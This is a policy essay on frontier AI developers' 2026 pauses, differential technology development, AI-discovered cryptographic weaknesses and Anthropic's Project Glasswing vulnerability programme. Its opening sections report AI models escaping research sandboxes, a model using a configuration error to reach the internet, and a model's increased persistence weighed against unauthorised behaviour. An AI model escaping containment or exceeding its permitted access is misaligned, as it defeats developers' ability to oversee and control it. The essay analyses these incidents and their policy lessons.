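OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026, both times because its own models had got out. After the July attack on Hugging Face, it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on tasks where they could execute code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When OpenAI announced this in August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, though Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller ones continued.

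In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training, testing and running its most capable models with tools. It briefly came close to following a strict version of the restriction inside its own laboratories.

The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, got out of their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it repaired what they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that training resumed with internet access barred. OpenAI had improved the sandbox so that it could go back to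 using agents. METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, but said they had not verified the repairs to those, so outsiders must partly trust OpenAI that the sandbox is safe.

OpenAI also delayed a product, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later, on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

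Competitors kept developing new models. The newsletter thezvi reported in late October that Google had announced Gemini 4 Carbon only two weeks after its previous model, Argon. It also reported that Carbon, which was not yet available to the public, led a new version of a widely used ranking. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in the same period.

This doesn't prove that rivals fill the gap, because Google must have started work on the model it announced in mid-October long before OpenAI's pause on 20 September, and would presumably have announced it anyway. Eleven days is also less than a tenth of a four-month lead. Testing whether restraint moves customers, researchers and money to less careful companies would require a pause long enough for a rival to change its plans and train a model in response.

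We also cannot tell from these pauses whether the world became safer. If the illustrative 21.6 per cent risk of a catastrophe were spread evenly over five years, the chance of one in any 11 days would be about 0.15 per cent, so there would almost certainly have been no catastrophe with or without a pause.

There is a little evidence about how a short pause affects the company that pauses. In October, both OpenAI and Anthropic published disproofs of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain problems, and thezvi reports that Anthropic also dated its finding to 16 October. OpenAI had resumed training after its pause only two weeks earlier and was evidently still level with Anthropic in this field. The coincidence also suggests that if either company had held back, the other would have published the result just as soon.

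Moonshot's release offers some evidence that one developer's restraint could limit another's models. The company deliberately made its model less capable at cyberattacks than it could have. It said that it did not want open weights to extend the frontier in this area, and that the model remained behind leading closed models. If Moonshot keeps to that rule, its limit depends partly on how capable the leading models are, so a leading developer that holds back could cause Moonshot to hold back too. But Moonshot also says it intends to raise the level over time, and this is one company's stated policy on one kind of ability.

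Anthropic's pause is longer and began without an incident. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public and had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the decision as costly, and it came 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut. The company used the time to move engineers to safety work and put sensitive models on isolated computers. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued, and that Amodei promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied with security by January.

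A few hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. This was a friendlier response than Karnofsky had predicted from some rivals, but it was only a proposal, without a matching delay. It is also hard to attribute to Anthropic's example, because OpenAI had recently had incidents of its own and both companies were already under political pressure.

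Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. Its chief executive, Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the difference to competition and to investors who want new models quickly. Anthropic set the rule itself and may lengthen the wait later. Amodei says only a law can make every developer comply.

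## Which tools to build first, and the link to differential technology development

A developer that adopts the restriction alone cannot slow its rivals, but it can choose what its builder model makes. In a given month, the model could write timetable software, fix flaws that a rival's agents might exploit, or find a way to train the next AI model for half the price. Fixing the flaws would make other people's agents less dangerous, but cheaper training would probably lead to more of those agents.

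*Differential technology development* means deliberately advancing technologies that reduce risk before technologies that increase it. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in a preprint on the concept, credit the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom proposed slowing down dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten humanity's survival, and speeding up technologies that protect against them. Even if people will eventually invent everything they can, the order still matters, such as whether a vaccine exists before somebody can make the virus.

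*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) develops the principle into advice for governments, funders and companies, modelled on climate policy, which has pushed low-emission technologies ahead of others. It distinguishes three kinds of risk-reducing technology, which can be illustrated with a coal-fired power station. A solar farm is a *substitute*, because it supplies the same electricity with less risk. Equipment that captures carbon dioxide at the chimney is a *safety technology*, because it makes the power station less harmful. A sea wall is a *defensive technology*, because it reduces the damage from climate change without changing the power station.

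Differential technology development works only if people can predict which technologies will raise or lower the risk, and can speed up or delay them. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. The peer-reviewed version of their paper, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), keeps these conditions but renames the approach.

They are less hopeful about delay. *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post on safety technologies, quotes their warning that delaying a technology may be difficult unless one actor, or a handful who coordinate, lead its development. AI in 2026 did not meet that condition, because the leading companies were sometimes a month apart. A developer acting alone can refuse to sell agents but can't delay other companies' agents, so it can follow only the part of Bostrom's principle that concerns speeding up protection.

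### Substitutes, defences and safety tools

Narrow tools can play each of these roles. A tax program substitutes for an agent that prepares tax returns. A repaired hospital booking system defends against other people's agents. A program that checks a sandbox for escape routes makes AI safer.

A substitute protects people only from the agents they would otherwise have used. A photographer who files her tax return with a narrow tool avoids the mistakes an agent might have made in her name, but a criminal's agent can still break into her bank. If the tool is good enough, some of the rivals' customers may switch to it and fewer agents will be running, but the remaining ones will be as dangerous as before.

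Defences don't require the cooperation of whoever runs the agent. A hospital, for example, can install the repaired booking system without the criminals' agreement. *Beyond Defensive Technology* cites a definition from research on how society can adapt to advanced AI, in which a defence makes it less likely that a potentially harmful use of an AI system causes actual harm.

A safety tool works only if the developer running the agents uses it. Suppose that in June 2026 another company had given OpenAI a package service with a proof that agents could not use it to reach the internet. OpenAI could have kept using agents, and the July attack on Hugging Face might not have happened. A careless developer has good reason to accept a free tool that prevents an expensive and embarrassing incident, but someone who wants an agent to attack a hospital does not. Safety tools therefore help mostly with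 carelessness, while defences also help against deliberate attacks.

In the illustrative example of five developers, the leader had a risk of 1 per cent and its four rivals 2 per cent each, for a total risk of 8.7 per cent. If the leader eliminated its own remaining risk, the total would fall to 7.8 per cent. If its tools instead cut each rival's risk to 1.5 per cent, the total would fall to 6.8 per cent, about twice the improvement. A developer that is already fairly safe may therefore do more good by reducing other developers' risks than by further reducing its own.

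### Whether a tool can arrive in time

Let *W* be the time it takes to write and check a protective tool, *U* the time it takes its users to install it, and *L* the lead time. The protection is in place before the danger begins if

*W* + *U* < *L*.

Suppose the lead time is four months, or about 17 weeks, which was roughly the lag for open models in 2026. A company with a popular messaging app wants to replace the code that lets two phones agree on a secret key, because it expects agents to find a flaw in the old code. The builder model writes the new code and a proof in one week, and inspectors spend four weeks on the specification. Automatic updates reach nearly all users in another six weeks. The company finishes in 11 weeks, with six to spare. It can move this fast because it controls the software at both ends of every conversation.

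A water company has the same flaw in 40,000 pumps and valves at 200 sites. The vulnerable code is in chips that nobody can update, so technicians have to replace them by hand. The builder model and the inspectors again take five weeks, but the technicians can replace only 100 chips a week, so they need 400 weeks. The last pump would remain vulnerable for about seven and a half years after the first unrestrained actor caught up.

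A better builder model would hardly help, because even if writing and checking took no time, the technicians would still need 400 weeks. The company might do better if the builder wrote a different tool, software for one new device at each site that checks every command before passing it on to the old pumps. At 100 devices a week, technicians would finish in two weeks, and the whole project would take seven. This protection is weaker, since someone who got past the device could still attack the pumps behind it, but the company would have it in time.

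A late tool still has some value. The pumps that get new chips after a year are safer from then on, so if attacks come at a steady rate, the company avoids many of them. But the chips will come too late if an attacker disables every pump in the first week.

### The encryption findings of December 2026

The case for the restriction so far assumes that a readable, narrow program is harmless if inspectors find nothing hidden in it. A report in The Free Press Journal on 5 December 2026 would contradict this. According to the newspaper, US officials had revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break certain encryption standards. These standards scramble information so that only someone with the right key can read it, and they protect financial systems, communications and national security secrets.

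The companies and the US government claim less than that. In a joint statement with OpenAI on the same day, Anthropic (2026) said researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies don't identify the cryptography or claim to have software that breaks it, and they say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public.

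The US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, had issued a warning three days earlier. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the agency described the discoveries, alongside possible advances in quantum computing, as a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information. But in a joint statement with two other agencies, the NSA said that recent AI advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. On 3 December, Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported the views of experts who had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. They too advised businesses to adopt new algorithms quickly. Outsiders can't tell how close the findings are to a working attack.

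But suppose a builder model did use such a finding to write a program that unscrambles messages, in 500 lines of clear, well-organised code. The program has no goals of its own, sends nothing over the internet and contains no backdoor. Inspectors could confirm all this and might even have a proof that its answers are always right. It would meet the definition of a narrow tool, yet it could be one of the most harmful programs anyone has written.

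Rumours spread in late November that AI had cracked RSA-2048, a widely used encryption method. They were apparently false, but The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* describes what could happen if someone did break it. Attackers could read protected traffic and forge digital signatures, which would put online banking, website certificates and software updates at risk. The risk to updates is especially serious for anyone trying to distribute protective tools, because a computer accepts a repair when its signature shows that it came from the right company. Attackers who could forge signatures could disguise their own programs as repairs, and automatic updates would no longer be a safe way to deliver real ones.

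A code-breaking program would also be easier to steal than the model that wrote it. If copying the weights took 11 days, copying a 100-kilobyte program at the same speed would take about a tenth of a second. An employee could also memorize the main mathematical idea. But the thief might still need a lot of computing power to use what they stole. When an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help break an 896-bit version of RSA in September, it took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips, even though that version is much weaker than RSA-2048.

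Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to their findings and will not publish their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards limit what a model may work on, both when it acts as an agent and when it only writes files. The restriction to building software has no such limit, and this case suggests that it needs one.

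### How long new encryption takes to spread

A defence against these weaknesses already exists. NIST, the American standards body, has published *post-quantum* algorithms, which are designed to withstand attacks from both quantum and ordinary computers. The two companies say these algorithms rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. No builder model has to invent the defence, so most of the delay is in *U*, the time people take to adopt it.

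Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, less than seven months after their statement. Everyone else will be slower. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that an executive order signed in June 2026 set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and gave agencies until 2035 to finish. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* instead says that the order moved the final deadline from 2035 to 2030. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports an earlier, longer estimate from the NSA, that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach every national security system.

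The R Street Institute, an American think tank, expects critical infrastructure such as power and water systems to change over unevenly. Much of it is privately owned, its systems depend on one another, and some operators have far less money and technical skill than others. So an operator that changes over quickly may still have to communicate with one that hasn't.

For these findings, the lead time is how long a hostile actor needs to discover the same weaknesses. Two companies separately found weaknesses in recent months, which suggests the lead time could be short, although they haven't said whether they found the same ones. If the lead time is a year, Anthropic and OpenAI will have changed their own systems in time, but many systems on the government's timetable will still be vulnerable.

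The timing condition is too lenient for secrets, because an adversary can record scrambled data now and read it later. The NSA says that adversaries are already doing this. For data that people have to keep secret for a period *K*, the condition becomes

*W* + *U* + *K* < *L*.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca has made a similar argument about quantum computers. Suppose that the new software is ready, users need six months to install it, and the lead time is a year. A company whose messages stop mattering after a week will be safe, but a clinic that must keep medical records private for 30 years will not. Anyone who recorded the clinic's traffic during those six months can read the records once they can break the old encryption.

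### Cheaper training and leaked code

Software that makes AI training cheaper can do harm without attacking anything. Suppose ten organisations want a model as capable as the builder model and can afford the £1 billion of computing power needed to train one. The builder model then writes a readable program that organises the calculations better and cuts the cost to £100 million. If 60 organisations can afford that, there are 50 more possible sources of agents.

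It would also shorten the lead time for everybody. If rivals used the program to catch up in 10 weeks instead of 17, the messaging company's 11-week project would no longer finish in time. A developer could keep the program to itself to stay ahead, but it would then have another secret to protect from theft.

Segerie and Gédéon see a similar danger in their own plan. It might lead to AI systems that repeatedly improve AI, or to a *compute overhang*, a large stock of computing power that a more efficient method can suddenly put to use. They are not too worried yet, because they consider the project a long shot and don't expect plain code to produce a more powerful AI than deep learning does. But they acknowledge that a system written in plain code might sometimes run extremely fast or need very little data. If such a system could do a researcher's work with a thousandth of the chips that a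 neural network needs, existing data centres could run a thousand times as many copies of it.

Readable code doesn't make a leak harmless, as Segerie and Gédéon acknowledge, and it might even make one worse. Reviewers can easily remove a dangerous capability from readable code, but a thief can just as easily add it back. Suppose a program tests a company's computers for weaknesses, and one function confirms that the company owns each computer before the test begins. A thief can find and delete that function in a minute. If the thief instead steals a neural network trained to refuse requests to test other people's computers, they have to retrain it, which takes more skill.

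Reading a program can show whether it does only what its makers claim, but not how people will use a program that works as claimed. To judge the code-breaking program, a reviewer needs to know more about banks and intelligence services than about programming. So even if people can read a program, the developer still has to decide separately whether to build it.

| Tool | Does it help against other people's agents? | What happens if it leaks? |
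|---|---|---|
| Tax calculator | No | Very little |
| New key-agreement code for a messaging app | Yes, once users have installed it | Very little |
| Sandbox with a machine-checked proof | Yes, if other developers use it | Very little |
| Scanner that finds flaws in any program | Yes, if owners repair the flaws first | Attackers can use it too |
| Software for cheaper AI training | No, and it makes more agents possible | Rivals catch up sooner |

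A developer that cares about total risk would start with the messaging code and the sandbox. It would refuse to build the software that makes training cheaper. It would offer the scanner only to people who can fix the flaws it finds, as Anthropic tried to do with Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing. The tax calculator would not reduce the risk from other people's agents, but its revenue might fund the other tools.

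### Knowledge that helps both sides

Sorting tools this way is often harder than the table makes it look, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that experts say AI can find weaknesses in encryption faster but can also help improve it.

Sometimes a single result does both. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had found a new approach to some of the mathematics behind lattice-based cryptography. Two widely adopted post-quantum standards depend on this mathematics, and the NSA wants people to move to the post-quantum standards. (The companies say this result is unrelated to the weaknesses in their joint statement.) The computer scientist Noah Stephens-Davidowitz said an attack based on the result would need an unrealistic amount of computing power, but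 Anthropic said it was now less confident in the two standards over the long run. Steven Murdoch, of University College London, pointed out that if lattice-based methods proved insecure, there would be no obvious replacement.

The result was also useful to defenders. Christopher Peikert, of the University of Michigan, thought it made unstructured lattices, another family of designs, look more secure. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, of MIT, recommended combining several systems, so that nobody has to know in advance which one will last. This partly answers the objection that nobody can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones, because a defender who combines several methods can be wrong about one of them and still be protected.

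Which side gains more also depends on how quickly defenders can fix flaws. A flaw in the messaging app is nearly useless to attackers after 11 weeks, but the same flaw in the water company's chips remains useful for years. A scanner that finds the flaw in both might therefore make messaging safer but the water supply less safe.

Anthropic and OpenAI defend their search for weaknesses by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This argument is weakest for a developer with a long lead, since its adversaries don't yet have an equal model, and it gets stronger as they catch up. But waiting is also risky, because the water company needs years of warning to replace its chips in time. An early search is best for systems that are slow to change if the developer can keep the results secret, but neither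 company's security is reportedly good enough to keep out a determined state.

### Who pays for protective tools

A developer that can identify the most protective tools may still build something else, because the people who benefit from those tools often don't pay for them. Suppose volunteers maintain free software that ten thousand hospitals use. A developer could use its builder model for a month to repair that software and earn nothing, or to write negotiation software and earn £50 million. Software that makes AI training cheaper might be worth even more, since the developer would be one of its customers.

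Sandbrink and colleagues suggest that governments could use differential technology development to decide which research to fund and how to regulate technology, and that philanthropic funders and companies with social-responsibility programmes could use it too. Their funding could pay for the hospital software, but only if somebody other than the developer cares about the order in which tools become available.

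Companies sometimes have a financial reason to do the right thing without such help. In OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, eight large companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the government's call for faster adoption and said they were helping other organisations to switch. Companies that earn their money over the internet would lose a great deal if people stopped trusting it. But Chris Hickman, of the security company Keyfactor, warned that critical infrastructure and organisations with few resources might not be able to move fast enough.

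Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has promoted *defensive acceleration*, or def/acc, in a series of essays. *Beyond Defensive Technology* describes it as a version of Bostrom's differential technology development that emphasises speeding up defence more than slowing down offence. This approach suits a developer acting alone, who can build defences without anyone else's agreement. Entrepreneur First, a British company that backs start-ups, has a def/acc programme, so at least some investors seem to think defence can be a business.

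Defensive acceleration is a good reply to the claim that one developer can do nothing useful. It is a weaker reply to the objection about profit, because start-ups will tend to build the defences that customers can afford. It also gives less guidance on what to refuse than on what to build. A developer could spend a year building excellent protective tools, fund the work by selling software that makes AI training cheaper, and so leave less time for anyone to install the tools.

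### Attacks that software cannot stop

Some attacks succeed even if every computer is secure. An agent might help somebody make a dangerous biological virus, or imitate a man's voice on the telephone to persuade his grandmother to send money. Her bank's software would be working correctly when it sent the money, because she approved the payment.

A builder model can help people design a physical defence faster, but they still have to make it and use it. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020. American regulators did not authorise it until December, after large trials, and most people waited longer for a dose. If the lead time had been four months, the vaccine would have come too late even if Moderna had designed it instantly.

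Drexler is more hopeful in *Reframing Superintelligence*, where he argues that a well-prepared world, with very capable AI services already working on its security, need not be vulnerable to hostile agents that arrive later. This is plausible for attacks that have to pass through a computer. For example, someone who wants to make a virus may have to order DNA from a supplier. A readable program can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, but the attacker can avoid this check by finding one supplier that doesn't use the program.

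Drexler's services are broader than narrow tools, but this difference matters less for a defence that comes with a proof. If the specification and the hardware are sound, no agent, however inventive, can exploit a type of flaw that the proof rules out. Detecting suspicious behaviour is harder, because the detector uses rules written in advance, and a hostile agent can keep changing its behaviour until it no longer matches them.

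## Project Glasswing as a partial test

A developer can give defenders early access to its best model so that they can repair important software before attackers have anything comparable. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. It said this general model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It kept the model from the public and gave about 50 organisations access. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and the company offered up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in June the company added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and health care.

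### Who may use the model and what it may do

Like a developer that adopts the restriction by itself, Anthropic was acting alone, and it wanted the model's work to lead to better software. The restriction would limit what the model may do, but Anthropic instead limited who could use it. Mythos Preview worked as an agent. Anthropic says the model found nearly all the flaws described in the company's first technical post, and worked out how to exploit many of them, "entirely autonomously, without any human steering". Under the restriction, it could have written a scanning program for people to run or a repair for them to review, but it could not have attacked a test copy of the software to confirm that a flaw was real.

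Anthropic moved closer to the restriction in August. Companies can now have Mythos 5, the successor model, scan their own code through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs but cannot ask the model for anything else. A person must approve each repair. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to a model, and that the risk is much lower when they can receive only a specific output, such as a repair. The model still does the scanning, so this restricts the customer more than the model.

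Glasswing therefore provides little evidence about whether a developer can stop its model from acting. It provides better evidence about whether protective work can be done in time and whether people can keep up with checking a very capable model's output.

### From 6,202 flaws to 75 repairs

The partners mostly searched their own software. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Many of these projects depend on volunteer *maintainers*, who decide what goes into the code and repair it when it breaks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) gives figures for each stage of the open-source work.

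By then Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Security researchers, nearly all from six outside firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 deserved a high or critical rating. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 (about 14 per cent).

The 530 include some flaws from outside the 1,094. Some maintainers had asked to see the model's findings before anyone checked them, and Anthropic had sent out 1,129 of these. It counted 175 of them among the 530 because Mythos Preview had rated them high or critical. The 75 patched flaws may include some of these too. Some of the 175 may be less serious than their ratings suggest, because the model tends to rate flaws too highly. Outside researchers agreed with its high or critical rating in only 62 per cent of the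 cases they checked.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time was still left. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic could miss those fixes. Many maintainers were also already overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

Anthropic also said that high or critical flaws take two weeks to patch on average. This probably understates the true time, because the average presumably covers only flaws already patched. The programme was about six weeks old, so the average could not yet include a flaw that would take four months to patch.

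The web browser Firefox did much better. While testing Mythos Preview, its developer, Mozilla, found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two Firefox versions before. Mozilla was searching its own code and had its own developers to repair it, so it didn't have to report the flaws to outsiders and wait for an answer. Companies using Claude Security patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic says they were this fast largely because they were also fixing their own code.

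### The figures in November

At the launch, Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and on the repairs it could disclose. Its May update came well within that time but left out how many flaws the partners had fixed in their own software. The partners had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity, and Anthropic said that describing them fully would still put users at risk. Anthropic does not seem to have published a fuller report in the summer.

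The best later figures come from a public dashboard that Anthropic (2026) opened in May, which covers open-source flaws of every severity. The table compares the dashboard's first counts with Anthropic's update of 2 November, which includes flaws found by other Claude models.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
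| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, checked or not | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

(The 14 per cent in May was for high and critical flaws only, so it is not the right figure to compare with November's 12 per cent.)

Maintainers had patched more than six times as many flaws as in May, and the share patched had doubled. Anthropic was right that more patches were on the way. But the 90-day window doesn't explain most of the gap. The window had closed by late August for everything reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, only 39 per cent of the reports would be covered, although that figure could be higher because Anthropic has since removed some reports as duplicates.

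Checking is slow too. Between the two dates, the outside firms checked about 190 findings a week. About 28,000 were still waiting in November, not counting those that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers. At the same pace, the firms would need almost three years to check them, even if Claude found nothing more.

This counts against the premise that people can check what a builder model produces. A report of a flaw is one of the easier things to check, because it often comes with a small program that triggers the flaw. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation as saying that a report with a working attack attached is "basically job done for an engineer". An inspector who must establish that a new program does nothing dangerous has no such shortcut. The restriction might still produce less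 to inspect, since a developer can ask for ten tools instead of scanning a thousand projects.

Anthropic responded by leaving maintainers to check some of the findings. On 8 October it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the model's reports directly to projects that sign up. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as still "bottlenecked on our human capacity". Anthropic recommends the service only to projects that can already keep up with serious reports.

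### What outsiders found

Almost all these numbers come from Anthropic, which sells the model. It decides which findings count as duplicates and relies partly on Claude to look for unannounced patches. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it about the details. Anthropic does publish a coded fingerprint for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. When it later reveals a flaw, anyone can check that the description matches the fingerprint. This stops the company from backdating discoveries, but it doesn't show whether a flaw was worth fixing.

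Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed the programme since April. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he compared severity ratings for the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. His November assessment, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), is harsher. It reports only 217 fixed flaws, 15 more than in September. He told Infosecurity Magazine that "fixes have stalled" (*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026).

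That goes too far. Garrity counted the entries marked as fixed in the ledger, while the dashboard showed 421 patches in September and 629 in November. On those figures, maintainers patched about 200 more flaws in two months. Garrity had pointed out in September that the two records disagreed, and Anthropic should explain why they still do.

Garrity also takes the ledger's roughly 1,670 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic delays reporting them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so the duplicates mostly show that the company had been counting some flaws twice. Other evidence supports Garrity's worry better. In September he found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and VulnCheck had earlier described a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely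 used encryption library, that another company, AISLE, found and helped to fix well before Anthropic's report.

Anthropic counts 94 per cent of checked findings as real, and one project's experience shows what that share can include. The data-transfer program curl runs in phones, cars and televisions. In May its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, described the first scan of curl in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Mythos reported five "confirmed" security flaws, and his team accepted one, of low severity.

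In November OSS Scanner sent curl another 45 reports. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team accepted five as security flaws, all of low severity, and treated 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. The last got the problem backwards, and applying its proposed fix would have created the weakness it described. This is a good argument for having people inspect a builder model's work, however long it takes.

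OSS Scanner did better in a test reported by Help Net Security. Professional testers reviewed 97 findings from 48 projects and judged only one invalid, though 11 repeated known problems or other findings. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the testers looked at findings rated high or critical, while the model had rated all but one of curl's 45 as low. Stenberg says that the reports are usually accurate, but that the models too often call a bug a security flaw.

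OSS Scanner also led to the repair of a much more serious flaw. A malicious server could in principle have used the flaw to run code on the computer of someone uploading a file. Stenberg calls it one of the worst in curl in a long time, although he thinks a real attack would be very hard. So maintainers can't ignore the reports, and each one takes time to read. Stenberg says curl's main maintainers are close to the limit of what they can manage. Since 26 October they have handled flaws of low and medium severity in public to get more help, which he admits gives attackers slightly longer to use them.

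### Whether the repairs came first

The timing condition required people to install the repairs before Anthropic's head start ran out. That head start began a few weeks before the April announcement, when some partners were already using the model, and when it ended depends on who was catching up.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may have caught up with Mythos Preview by May, about a month after the announcement. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. If Chinese models stayed four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, they would have reached that level between August and November.

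Anthropic itself shortened the wait. Also on 2 June, it said that no developer it knew of had safeguards good enough for a general release of a model like this. Later that month it released Fable 5, the filtered version of Mythos 5. The US government soon ordered it to suspend access to both models, but they were available again by August. As long as its filters worked, Fable 5 gave attackers less than the partners had. But a company that planned its repairs around Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months would have seen a Mythos-class model go on public sale within weeks.

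The government also slowed a rival. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) reports that in late June the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, because of the same concerns about cyberattacks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. So at least part of the head start came from government action, which a developer acting alone can't count on.

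Firefox met the timing condition easily against everyone except perhaps OpenAI. Mozilla had fixed its 271 flaws by 22 May, and browsers update themselves within days. Most of the open-source flaws did not meet the condition. Maintainers had patched 97 by the time GPT-5.5 caught up, and 629 by November, when open models may have been close to catching up. These figures overstate how well users were protected, because Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once its maintainers release a repair, whether or not anyone has installed it.

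Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives maintainers less time to repair flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic aims to share the details of high or critical flaws after 30 days and of other flaws after 45, instead of 90 days for both. This makes sense if attackers can soon find the same flaws themselves, because secrecy then protects nobody. But if maintainers can't work faster, more flaws will become public before anyone has repaired them. The policy partly allows for this with 14-day extensions and a promise not to flood a project with reports.

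### A head start or a wasted delay

An optimist can point out that a repaired flaw stays repaired no matter who gets the next model. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, that made it possible to forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. It also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. Maintainers have fixed both. One repair like these can protect more people than a hundred in obscure projects, so 12 per cent of reports may account for much more than 12 per cent of the benefit.

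A pessimist will answer that Anthropic gave the world a few months and that people spent most of them sorting reports. Anthropic had found far more flaws than anyone could handle, and by the autumn the same maintainers were also getting reports from everybody else's models. Stenberg thinks somebody else would probably have found the same flaws if curl had not signed up for OSS Scanner.

Each is right about different software. The delay was useful where the code's owner had paid developers and could update its users quickly, as Mozilla could. Where fixing a flaw meant waiting for an outside firm and then for a volunteer, most of the delay passed before anything happened. The messaging company and the water company in the earlier examples differed in the same way, except that the water company was short of technicians and the open-source projects are short of maintainers.

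Neither side can yet point to attacks prevented. Garrity counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws that he could credit to Anthropic, found that attackers had used only two, and concluded that the danger was overstated. But we would also expect few attacks if the repairs came in time. His count excludes flaws that Anthropic has found but nobody has patched, and attacks on those matter most for this question.

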